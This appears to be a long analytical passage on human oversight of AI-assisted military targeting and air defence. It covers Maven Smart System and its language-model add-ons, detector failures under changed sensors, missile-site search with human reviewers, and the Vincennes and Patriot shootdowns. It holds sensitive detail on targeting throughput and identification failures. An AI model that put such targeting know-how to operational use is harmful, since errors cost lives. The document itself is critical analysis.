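From 2020, the 18th Airborne Corps tested Maven Smart System for targeting in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. For *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Probasco interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one development exercise in June 2023. Soldiers and developers worked in 90-day cycles of building, testing, feedback and release, timed to fit the exercises. In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but the soldiers knew it could do better and worked with the developers to improve it.

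This role differs from accepting or rejecting a box because the soldiers had watched the system long enough to recognise a pattern in its errors, and could reach somebody able to change it. Rejecting 50 bad detections one at a time may protect 50 decisions, but a reviewer who realises that rain caused them all can help prevent many later errors.

The most quoted claim about Maven's efficiency also comes from the exercises. Probasco writes that the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, widely seen as the most efficient in US military history. The corps had roughly 20 people in its cell, while the Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff.

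The brief does not define "performance" or give an error rate for either cell. Michael Kurilla, the general who championed the project, judged its progress by the efficiency of targeting, and the comparison is best read as one of how much targeting work each cell did with how many people. Two cells could each approve 100 targets a day while one makes two mistakes and the other makes ten. Scarlet Dragon would be a good place to measure error rates, because the organisers know where the practice targets are.

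The settings also differ, because even a live-fire exercise has no enemy who moves, hides and lies as much as a real army defending its country. The 20 people also don't include those who labelled the images or wrote the software, which involved at least 21 companies. Some of the work that people once did in the cell now happens at earlier stages, where a mistake in a label can affect every later user.

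Even so, the claimed saving in labour is impressive. Before such a system, staff moved information between separate programs by hand, which caused delays and copying errors unrelated to anyone's judgement. Removing those is an improvement. But Army leaders next wanted units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, choosing targets and dismissing them. If a cell of 20 people did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Whether the decisions could be high-quality would depend on how much checking had been done before they reached the cell.

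### Validating machine labels, and what language models added

Today's interface puts a yellow box around a potential target that a detector has found in live drone or satellite video. According to CSIS, which draws on public demonstrations, the user can select the object and see a list of available aircraft or weapons nearby, compared by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can then order the strike and watch its effects, all in the same program. Analysts are still responsible for validating the machine's labels, and CSIS says the platform makes this "quick and straightforward".

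Manson counted six points in the decision cycle at which a human took part among the staff she watched in 2023 and 2024. She told Hendrix that with Maven Smart System, computers were replacing people at three of those points, and the human was becoming a supervisor at another. A person still made the final decision to strike.

The platform gained language models later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks. Claude has supplied the platform's language functions, although Anthropic and the Pentagon have since fallen out over terms of use. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at the NGA, told Manson that such models help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. They can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time. Other tools answer questions about uploaded documents or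 help decide which intelligence the US may share with allies.

Accounts differ on how close these models come to choosing targets. Air Force Times reports that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* calls it an add-on that gives no direct targeting recommendations and mainly helps the operator work with the platform's other parts. Manson told Bateman that language models do not do the visual detection, but speed up the processes that lead to a decision. None of these accounts disputes that other components find the objects. The disagreement over ranking matters because a ranked list affects which targets a busy staff examines first and which it may never reach.

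A language model's output is harder to check than a yellow box around a detected object. An analyst can look at the pixels inside the box and see that the object is a water tanker. To check a language model's statement that launchers have been gathering near a town at night, the analyst would have to go back through the detections behind it, some of which may be wrong. A fluent summary can also be mistaken for separate evidence when it only restates the same detections.

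### Five thousand targets a day

An anonymous official at the NGA told Manson that computer vision raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that adding language models raised it to 5,000. Later accounts describe these figures differently. *Point, click, destroy* says America can "identify and hit" 5,000 targets, while GZERO Media (2026), reporting on an interview with Manson, says the system could "process" 1,000 and then 5,000.

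Hitting a target is considerably different from processing one, because it takes aircraft, missiles and crews rather than only software and staff. The figure is best taken as a stated capacity. In the Iran war, by Manson's count, US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours but about 6,000 in the first ten days, an average of 600 a day. AI also cannot be credited with the whole increase, because shared data and fewer separate programs would have saved time even without a detector.

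CSIS maintains that the platform "can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It infers this from the interface, which lets people assign tasks and validate labels, and cites no measurement of errors before and after. Figures Cukor gave in March 2026 lend the inference some support. He said his people had previously spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. At that ratio, a target that took 100 minutes would have got three minutes of analysis. If software did all the gathering, the same people could handle 33 targets in that time and still spend three minutes analysing each. A tenfold rise therefore need not have reduced the scrutiny each target received.

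A rise from under 100 targets to 5,000 is more than fiftyfold, however. With the same staff, it would leave less than two minutes for each target, even if gathering data took no time. At some point, greater speed starts to reduce the time for analysis, and having a button for validation doesn't change where that point is. It could be well above or below 33 times, because Cukor was giving an impression rather than the result of a time study, and the number of users has grown a great deal.

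According to GZERO Media, Manson describes a process moving so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding. Her example is an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic, came round to the system and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each item. Defense One likewise argues that targeting now moves faster than people can validate it, though it relies heavily on a single strike, on a school in Minab during the Iran war.

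The targeter's clicking does not prove automation bias, because an expert can recognise an obvious tank in a second, and if nearly all the items were correct, he was right to accept nearly all of them. His commanders should still worry that he would have clicked in much the same way if the items had been wrong for a reason he could not see. If anyone then used his acceptances as new training labels, the detector would be trained on its own mistakes as if they were correct. CSIS is right that the platform gives analysts the means to check its detections, and probably more sources to check against than they ever had. Manson's targeter is evidence that at least one analyst made little use of them, but he is one of roughly 80,000 users, by CSIS's estimate.

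Manson told Hendrix that, to settle the matter, the military would have to disclose how long it takes over each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate and vet each target. Supporters of the platform told her that it tags every piece of data and lets investigators trace a decision back through the system, so both should be recoverable.

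## Two image-recognition projects: one misled by its training data, one helped by expert checking

Maven's detectors lost accuracy when they moved from desert to jungle or snow. A smaller US Air Force experiment, made public in 2021, shows that a program's confidence may not fall when its accuracy does. A 2017 University of Missouri project had fewer than 100 training examples from the country it was searching, but with people checking its output, it found nearly every missile site in an area about the size of mainland Portugal.

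### A recogniser that was confidently wrong

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports an experiment described by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. The program first worked on angled views of one surface-to-surface missile. It then received data from a different sensor, used to search for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was now right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it estimated its accuracy at 90%.

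The 90% was therefore the program's estimate of its own accuracy, not a measured success rate. Simpson gave no measured accuracy for the original conditions, and his 25% was a rough spoken figure. Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", but Simpson described a change of data and mentioned no field trial. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the drop can't be attributed to the angle alone.

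The confidence stayed high because of how such programs usually calculate it. An image classifier gives each possible answer a score, then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. Training pushes the number for the correct answer towards one. These numbers reflect how strongly a picture matches the patterns the program has learned, and the calculation does not account for a change in the camera's position. Suppose the program had learned to recognise a missile by its long side profile and the shadow beneath it. The profile is not visible from overhead, but a pipe or a lorry trailer may produce a similar pattern and a high score.

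An ordinary test would probably have missed this. Engineers often train a program on part of a collection and test it on the rest. If all 1,000 pictures show one missile from the side, the 200 held back for testing do too, and a program that relies on the side profile will do well on them. Testing on 2,000 more such pictures would only measure the same thing more precisely. The test has to include pictures from the sensors and angles that the force will use.

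Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, and didn't think the Air Force should give up on such programs. More varied data would help, but armed forces may have a lot of overhead imagery and very little from other angles. Chinese and Russian missiles are also hard to photograph from any angle.

A reviewer who trusted the program's confidence scores would expect about 10 wrong answers in every 100 but would actually get 75. The online fact-checkers did best when the AI decided every case in which it was confident. Here, that arrangement would probably have let most of the errors through.

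### Building a detector from 94 missile sites

The Missouri team looked for surface-to-air missile sites, which defend an area against aircraft, in satellite images of south-east China. Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, started from a public list of such sites around the world. An analyst checked that a satellite image of each entry showed a missile site and moved the marker to the centre. A more experienced analyst then reviewed the saved images and rejected doubtful ones. This left 2,570 sites, of which the team dropped 361 that were too large for the network's input window.

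The analysts accepted a site if it had several launch areas and related features, such as radar platforms, in a recognisable pattern. They couldn't require missiles to be visible, because crews move launchers between sites or hide them in buildings.

For every picture with a missile site, the team also took four without one, each from 5 km to the north, south, east or west. This made it harder for the network to use the surrounding land as a shortcut, like the muddy track under the trucks.

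For the search itself, the team trained a network only on pictures of the 94 Chinese sites outside the search area. They shifted, flipped and rotated these pictures and added black-and-white copies, bringing the total to 893,376. The copies helped the network learn to recognise sites that were off-centre or rotated, but they couldn't add any kind of site that was missing from the original 94.

This network was 98.2% accurate on Chinese pictures held back from training, while a network trained on the worldwide collection was 96.4% accurate on worldwide pictures. Marcum and colleagues conclude that a small, uniform training set can beat a large, varied one. That may be true, but Chinese sites look more alike, so this network had an easier test. Testing both networks on the same Chinese pictures would have been a fairer comparison.

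The team also dealt with differences between the training images and the search area before running the network. About 3% of the area had only black-and-white images, so they added black-and-white copies to the training set. They left out about another 5% because its images were much less detailed than the training images. None of the known sites were in the excluded area, but a real user would have had to search it by eye.

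### 2,079 candidates in 42 minutes

The search area contained 16 known sites, including two not on the public list. Three students with an average of about 700 hours' experience of satellite imagery searched it unaided, and all three found both unlisted sites.

The network then examined 19.7 million overlapping pictures of the area and marked 9,278 of them, about one in 2,100. Grouping neighbouring marks reduced these to 2,079 candidates, which covered 0.15% of the land. Six other people accepted or rejected each candidate on a simple web page.

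| Who searched | Average time | Sites each person found, out of 16 | False reports in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three experienced students, unaided | 57.2 hours | 15, 14, 12 | 2 |
| Four novices with the shortlist | 42 minutes | 15, 15, 14, 11 | 3 |
| Two people with at least 1,000 hours' experience, with the shortlist | 43 minutes | 15, 15 | 0 |

Novices using the shortlist were 81 times faster than the unaided students, whose time is adjusted to cover the same land as the network, and about as accurate, so the shortlist mainly saved time. The comparison leaves out about 23 hours of computing to prepare the training pictures and train the network, about 13 hours to run it over the area, and the work of checking the original list. The groups were also very small, and one of the two experienced reviewers was a co-author who had prepared the briefing for the others.

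At most 15 of the 2,079 candidates were real, so about 99.3% (q in the earlier formula) were wrong when they reached the reviewers. Of the 58 candidates that the novices accepted between them, three (5.2%) were wrong. The experienced reviewers accepted no wrong candidates.

Nobody using the shortlist found the sixteenth site, though all three unaided students did. The network had detected it with 99.999% confidence, but the grouping step discarded any mark that had no neighbours, so the reviewers never saw it. People reviewing a shortlist can remove false alarms, but they can't restore what the software has left out.

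### Why a glance was enough

The reviewers did well even though they worked quickly and had many candidates to check, albeit few relative to the area of land searched. The novices spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each candidate, and the faster of the experienced reviewers spent less than 0.8 seconds.

A second was enough because the question was simple and could be answered from the picture. A typical site has four to six launch pads in a ring around a command position, often joined by roads and protected by earth banks. After an hour's briefing and about 15 examples, a person can recognise that pattern, or see at once that a candidate is a fish farm or a roundabout. Reviewers also saw more of the surroundings than the network, which examined squares about 230 metres across. The web page showed each candidate within a square 1,280 metres across, so a reviewer could check whether the nearby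 roads and buildings made sense.

Other conditions helped too. Reviewers who reject more than 99% of the software's candidates are unlikely to start trusting it too much. They also had no deadline and faced no enemy. Marcum and colleagues gave them a key to go back and correct mistakes, because repetitive keystrokes cause errors even among experts.

The same reviewers would have done much worse if asked whether a site was in use. Marcum and colleagues say people often can't tell an active site from an inactive or abandoned one using a single image. Approving an attack would also require knowing who was there. More time with the same image would not have answered either question, but later images or intercepted signals might have.

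### Cutting the false alarms

A detector that scores extremely well in tests can still overwhelm its reviewers with errors. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020), in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, calculate that a detector with 99% accuracy could make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres. They warn that this leads to "error fatigue" and gives analysts a poor opinion of the software. The flickering marks in Maven's Somalia trial had a similar effect.

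Their follow-up searched the same part of China with a newer network, which produced 354 candidates, including all 16 sites and 338 false alarms. The team then trained separate detectors for the parts of a site, using thousands of labelled launch pads, missiles and launcher vehicles. If a candidate looked like a missile site but had no pads or launchers nearby, the software could now drop it, much as a person would, though it learned what to look for from the labels.

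The best combination that kept all 16 sites left 39 false alarms. Another left only 11 but missed a real site. If people are going to review the list, the longer one is probably better, because they can dismiss the 28 extra false alarms in minutes but won't find a site missing from the list. A reviewer who took 42 minutes to check all 55 candidates on the longer list would spend about 46 seconds on each.

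Nobody reviewed these shorter lists, so the figures measure the software alone. They may also overstate its performance somewhat, because the team tried more than 200 combinations and reported the ones that did best on the same 16 sites.

Adding expert knowledge directly didn't always help. The team ranked the candidates using weights chosen by an expert, who gave launch pads the most weight. In one version this improved the real sites' average position from 17.9 to 15.9, but in another it worsened it from 20.3 to 22.9. A perfect ranking would have given 8.5.

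### When labellers disagree

The Missouri team could decide most labels by looking for launch pads. Many objects have less definite features, and the clearest recent measurements of how much labellers disagree about them come from civilian images.

For *RipBench* (2026), a collection of images of rip currents, two experts each relabelled 200 of the other's images without seeing the original labels. The usual measure of agreement divides the area two outlines share by the total area they cover, so two boxes of equal size score 0.5 if they share two-thirds of their area. The experts scored at least 0.5 on 95–98% of the currents, but at least 0.75 on only 52–68%. A model that scores badly by the stricter standard may therefore match one expert's labels as closely as the other expert does.

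The experts agreed with each other about equally well from every viewpoint, while the models' performance varied with the viewpoint. This fits Simpson's account, in which a new viewpoint was among the changes that made the program fail. However, the experts had already decided whether each image contained a current, so the test measured only whether they agreed on its outline.

*Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) describes a dataset of damage to structures such as bridges. Non-expert labellers disagreed mainly about whether a defect was present. The team replaced independent labelling with detailed guidelines and a check of 10% of each batch by staff whom experts had trained. If more than 10% of the labels in the sample were false or missing, the checkers sent the whole batch back. The process produced 47,795 corrections in 2,922 images, or about 16 per image.

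Manzini and colleagues cite a study of land-cover labels in satellite images that found agreement between annotators to be a strong sign of reliability. Agreement is a weaker sign when the annotators share a blind spot. *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (2026) notes that poor visibility can also increase errors and disagreement, and that researchers have paid this little attention. Armed forces can't avoid the problem because their opponents deliberately hide things.

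Some labelling errors come from how the work is managed rather than from misreading an image. Practitioners interviewed for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) blamed ambiguous instructions, information lost when work passed between teams, and poor records of who had checked what. Without such records, an engineer who finds a wrong label can't easily tell whether it was a slip or a misunderstanding that affected thousands of other labels.

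### Expert labels that armed forces throw away

Armed forces employ people who label images as part of their normal work. Naval mine hunters scan the seabed with sonar, and operators mark what they think each object is. *Deep Mix* (Vasankari, Borzyszkowski and colleagues, 2025) used such data from the Finnish Navy to train models to recognise mines, mine-like objects, rocks and wrecks.

The best result was 73.29% accuracy, after the team merged mines and mine-like objects into one category. Vasankari (2026), a former naval officer, concludes in *War Machine Learning*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Turku, that the models were not reliable enough for operational use, and blames the data. The team had only 1,299 images, from a system that had already reduced their resolution and recorded only approximate positions for the objects. Experts had done the labelling, but nobody had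 designed the system to preserve their work for training.

He argues that this is common. Military systems typically use data for one immediate task and then discard what the operator noticed. He proposes requiring new equipment to save operators' labels and corrections along with the original sensor data. During ten days in Ukraine in July 2025, he found that drone pilots' stations could record video, but was told that nobody made coordinated use of it afterwards. He calls his analysis of data collection there largely speculative because companies were reluctant to discuss it.

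Saving every correction would help only if the corrections were right. The Missouri novice who missed four of the 15 sites on the shortlist would have trained the network to classify four real missile sites as something else. A second reviewer could have caught these mistakes before retraining, as the experienced analyst did when the team built the original collection.

Vasankari also thinks armed forces ask the wrong thing of reviewers. He considers it unrealistic to have people second-guess a system that is supposed to outperform them. He would have them supply missing context instead, so the question about a reviewer would be "Does he or she know something the system does not?" This suits cases like the barracks that had become a clinic, but it assumes that the system is better at the rest of the task. In the Missouri search, people second-guessed every candidate, and more than 99% were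 wrong.

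## Patriot and Aegis: two air-defence systems and opposite human errors

Vasankari's doubts about people second-guessing a machine fit what happened in 1988, when the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Several of the crew had reported that it was descending towards the ship, but their Aegis system correctly showed it climbing. In 2003, US Army crews made the opposite error. Their Patriot system wrongly classified two allied aircraft as enemy missiles, and the crews accepted the classification and fired.

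Aegis, on ships, and Patriot, on land, each combine radar, computers and interceptor missiles. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, shows that the two systems have similar settings. In both, either a person or the software can identify a radar track. The software can also pick out threatening tracks for a person to engage, or engage them itself unless somebody stops it. The same operator may therefore be in the loop or on the loop, depending on the mode.

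Both systems ran mainly on programmed rules. Engineers had decided in advance which speeds, courses and signals would classify a track as a missile, so investigators could later examine those criteria and find that some were too broad. A trained detector has no such list, and its mistakes are harder to predict and repair. The accidents are therefore a poor guide to how a machine-learning system will fail, but a better one to how people handle a system's output when they expect an attack and have very little time.

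### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late. Airlines shared the airport with Iran's air force. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's radar detected the Airbus 47 nautical miles away. About seven minutes later, Vincennes destroyed it with two missiles, killing some 290 people.

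The ship's data tapes show that the Airbus was flying normally, climbing steadily inside its air corridor. It replied correctly to identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio signal that prompts an aircraft's transponder to send a code. It replied only in Mode III, which airliners use but military aircraft can use too.

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, but the official investigation contradicts this. An operator first labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy". Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the US Department of Defense report that Aegis could not identify aircraft types. The radar operators also could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. The crew had accurate readings of height, speed and course, but had to identify the aircraft themselves.

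Their mistake began with a separate IFF device. The sailor supervising identification used it to query the aircraft and saw a military code that intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. He had set the device to query the area around Bandar Abbas, and its range setting did not follow the airliner as it flew away, so for almost 90 seconds it could still pick up replies from near the airport. Investigators thought a military aircraft on the ground there could have replied, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, but nobody could confirm the source. The main Aegis system never linked the code to the airliner, but the supervisor announced a possible F-14 and a colleague put that label on the large display.

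This first error was closer to trusting a machine than to overruling one. If the investigators' explanation is right, the code was genuine but came from another aircraft. The crew didn't work out why the main system never showed the code. One officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge it. The identification supervisor had also checked the airline timetable, but it was of little help because the flight was running late.

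The second error concerned altitude. The captain received correct heights until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, whose job included keeping the commanders informed, began reporting that it was descending, though his own console showed it climbing. When the first missile left the ship, the aircraft was at 12,950 feet and still climbing. Crew members later recalled heights of between 6,000 and 10,000 feet. One remembered 7,800 feet, the height of the falling wreck 33 seconds after the missile hit.

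Two Navy medical specialists suggested that the coordinator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced of a particular story unconsciously distorts new information to fit it. Plenty of evidence supported the story of an attack. Intelligence had warned of one that weekend, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark the year before. The pilot of the approaching aircraft also did not respond to repeated radio warnings, probably because he was busy talking to air traffic control. The US Department of Defense report offers a simpler possibility, that the coordinator called out the falling range and his listeners took it for altitude.

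Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. During that time one of his guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the desks. His own display was set to show the gunboats. He held fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles because his crew had detected no fighter radar. His air-warfare adviser then passed on the reports of a descent without checking the readout in front of him. The large screens the two men shared couldn't show altitude.

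Senior officers disagreed about whether the altitude error changed the outcome. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. He also argued that the crew would probably have done the same without the F-14 label, because the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy. The investigators were closer to Crist's view, writing that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. If Crowe was right, the airliner might not have been saved even if the crew had read the display perfectly. They would have needed information that Aegis didn't provide, such as a report from a pilot close enough to see the aircraft.

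### A Tornado and an F/A-18

Patriot's main task in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. Its crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signals. On 22 March, as a British Tornado began its descent to its base in Kuwait, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing the pilot and navigator.

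The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, traces the Tornado's classification as an anti-radiation missile to very broad criteria, based on such missiles from all over the world. The inquiry board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. If the Patriot crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on recognising false alarms.

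The crew also lacked information that might have helped them correct the software. The Tornado didn't answer the IFF query, most likely because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send encrypted queries, but it hadn't loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. A complete power failure would presumably have prevented a Mode 1 reply too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider air picture.

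It's therefore hard to say how far the crew showed automation bias. The symbol on their screen and the silent transponder both suggested a missile, and they might have died if they had waited. The best reason for doubt was the number of friendly aircraft in the sky. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted some 41,000 coalition sorties and only nine engagements of ballistic missiles. If the software misclassified one sortie in 5,000, a rate invented here for illustration, it would produce about eight false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly half of its missile alarms would be wrong. A crew trained mainly on real attacks would have had little reason to expect so many false alarms.

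On 2 April, a Patriot battery near Karbala shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes how one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery did too. Each report made the other crews more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

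Central Command's summary did not explain why the operators mistook the jet for a missile. But the three stations' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two used the same kind of system and the third had heard from the first before reaching its own conclusion. Similarly, a second reviewer's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if both reviewers consult the same outdated database.

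In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The Defense Science Board counts this among the war's three Patriot friendly-fire incidents, although the Patriot crew did not make the error. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage. However, Breaking Defense notes that two of Patriot's 11 launches (18%) mistakenly brought down allied aircraft, even with human review.

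### How the two services used their systems

Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army had built in a bias towards the machine and the Navy a bias towards the human. Their evidence comes from guidance, staffing and training:

| | Army with Patriot | Navy with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors help to identify a track, even when the software could do it |
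| Training | Critics said it favoured "rote drills" over judgement | A 1991 manual warns that IFF equipment may fail and makes the crew responsible |
| What went wrong | Crews accepted a false classification | The crew reported a descent that the system did not show |

The comparison is stronger on the Army side. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, so a person had to confirm the engagement, and did. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working on Army air defence. Breaking Defense quotes his conclusion that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". This is compatible with the British inquiry, which called the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained but found the content of that training inadequate.

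The Navy evidence is weaker because the 1991 manual appeared three years after the Vincennes accident. It can't show how that crew had been trained, and it may reflect lessons from the accident. Under the manual, crews must assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they can't get the correct IFF reply. This rule teaches them to doubt the equipment but does little to protect an airliner. There is also little sign that the Vincennes crew distrusted Aegis, since they mostly listened to each other instead of reading its displays.

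The organisation of Vincennes's own crew did matter. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him, which left a less experienced officer coordinating air defence. According to the US Department of Defense, the tactical information coordinator thought this officer was weak and began to act as a leader himself, and everyone accepted the coordinator's reports. The experienced officer also had to handle radio reports on both the gunboats and the aircraft, which left him less able to judge the aircraft for himself.

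### Can the accidents separate the causes?

Kahn and colleagues conclude that managing the people who use an AI system "deserves equal consideration" with the technical side. This is sensible practical advice, but two services and a handful of accidents can't show that the human and technical sides matter equally. The accidents were 15 years apart, and the Army and Navy differed in much more than training. A Patriot battery without its communications equipment had to identify a supposed missile in about a minute. Vincennes had a large crew and more time, but was in the middle of a gun battle.

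Investigators have explained the Tornado shootdown in several ways. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports Central Command's finding that the aircraft's IFF failure led to the misidentification and that the Patriot crew had followed procedure. The British inquiry also cited the classification criteria, training, airspace planning and other factors. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* describes an Army Research Laboratory review of the 2003 incidents that blamed both crews who misused the automation and designers who automated functions without enough thought for the people who would operate them. Ding (2024) puts more weight on procurement, arguing that officials' and contractors' software choices were central in both the Vincennes and Patriot cases.

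These explanations can all be true. A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, a delay in firing probably would have, and narrower criteria might have. When an accident requires several failures, preventing any one of them prevents the accident, so there is no obvious way to divide the blame. It is more useful to ask which failures are likely to recur. A transponder fault affects one aircraft, while training crews to trust the software affects how they respond to every false alarm.

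The accidents also don't show how often crews got it right. Nobody has published a count of how often Patriot crews rejected a false missile or Aegis crews corrected a wrong label, so the two services' error rates can't be compared. One crew that got it right was on the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from Vincennes. Two of its members thought Flight 655 was a regular pilgrim flight, and the captain judged the aircraft no threat after considering its course, the lack of radar signals, what an F-14 could do to a ship and what earlier flights had done. His decision was easier than Rogers's because the aircraft was not heading for his ship. Still, two crews from the same navy reached opposite conclusions about the same aircraft, so a service-wide bias can't be the whole explanation.

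The Army is not the only service to have shot down friendly aircraft. In December 2024, a month after the comparison appeared, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, according to Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Both aviators ejected safely.

More human control would not have been enough to fix both kinds of error. The Defense Science Board recommended it for Patriot, along with new software, displays and training, but the Vincennes crew already had plenty of control. Less control can also be safer. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The right amount of control depends on whether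 the person or the machine is more reliable at the task. In 2003, Patriot's software was poor at telling a few missiles from thousands of friendly aircraft.

To separate the effects of training and design, a force would have to vary one while holding the other constant, as experiments on automation bias can. The Navy could start with a recommendation from Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Vincennes investigation, that some of the approaching drones in live missile exercises fly like airliners, with the proper IFF codes, close to simulated attackers. If crews with the same training faced these drones with and without altitude on the large screen, the Navy could measure how much the display mattered. It could then keep the display the same and vary the training.

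## The aircraft-identification experiment: members of the public and West Point cadets

Lauren Kahn, who also worked on the comparison of Patriot with Aegis, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, designed an experiment around a task similar to the Vincennes crew's, in which people had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The researchers knew the right answer in every case and decided what advice each person got. This came closer to rerunning an event with a different crew or a more accurate system, which investigators of the Vincennes and Patriot accidents couldn't do. Kahn and Horowitz first gave the task to members of the public in nine countries. In 2025, with Laura Resnick Samotin, they gave it to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

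### Ten aircraft and a second opinion

A participant first learns that three features distinguish the two sides' aircraft: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. The participant then completes five practice rounds with no time limit, a clear view and immediate feedback.

The participant then completes ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to classify each aircraft as friendly or enemy. The first five rounds are easier because, although the aircraft is partly covered, the visible features are still enough to classify it. In the last five, one of the three features is completely hidden.

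After the participant answers, a "team member" usually recommends an answer. The team member is either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described on screen as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still in testing. The participant sees their first answer again and can keep or change it. In about one round in nine, the participant reads that the team is out of reach, and the first answer stands.

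The researchers chose at random whether the advice would be right, so a supposedly well-tested source was no more accurate than one still in testing. Both were right about half the time, but nothing on the screen showed this.

With advice like this, whether participants should switch answers when they disagree with it depends entirely on their own skill. Suppose someone identifies a share p of the aircraft correctly. They are right and the advice is wrong in p/2 of all rounds, and they are wrong and the advice is right in (1 − p)/2. So when they disagree, they are right with probability p. Someone who gets 77% of aircraft right should keep every answer, while someone who is guessing would do equally well by switching.

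### Knowledge of AI and willingness to switch

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of the nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants changed their answer after 23% of recommendations. Random advice contradicts a person about half the time, so participants may have changed their answer in as many as 46% of disagreements.

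Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how people's reliance on the algorithm's advice depended on what they knew about AI. They scored each person's AI background using two quiz questions, how much the person had heard or read about AI, and experience with programming or with products that use AI. They expected a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. They predicted that complete novices would be averse to the algorithm's advice, people with some knowledge would rely on it too much, and well-informed people would rely on it about as much as its accuracy warranted.

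The results roughly followed this curve. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the lowest scores, rose to 25% for those nearer the middle and fell to 16% for those with the highest.

These percentages show how often people changed their answers, whether or not they were right to do so. Calling the 20% "averse" and the 25% "biased" assumes that the right rate lies between them, which the curve can't show. Better evidence of calibration comes from people who did badly during practice. Among those with little AI background, about half of the switches after AI advice corrected a mistake, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. However, few people were at the top of the scale, because only 25 of the 9,000 got both quiz questions fully right. They may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to AI, such as how carefully they read the instructions.

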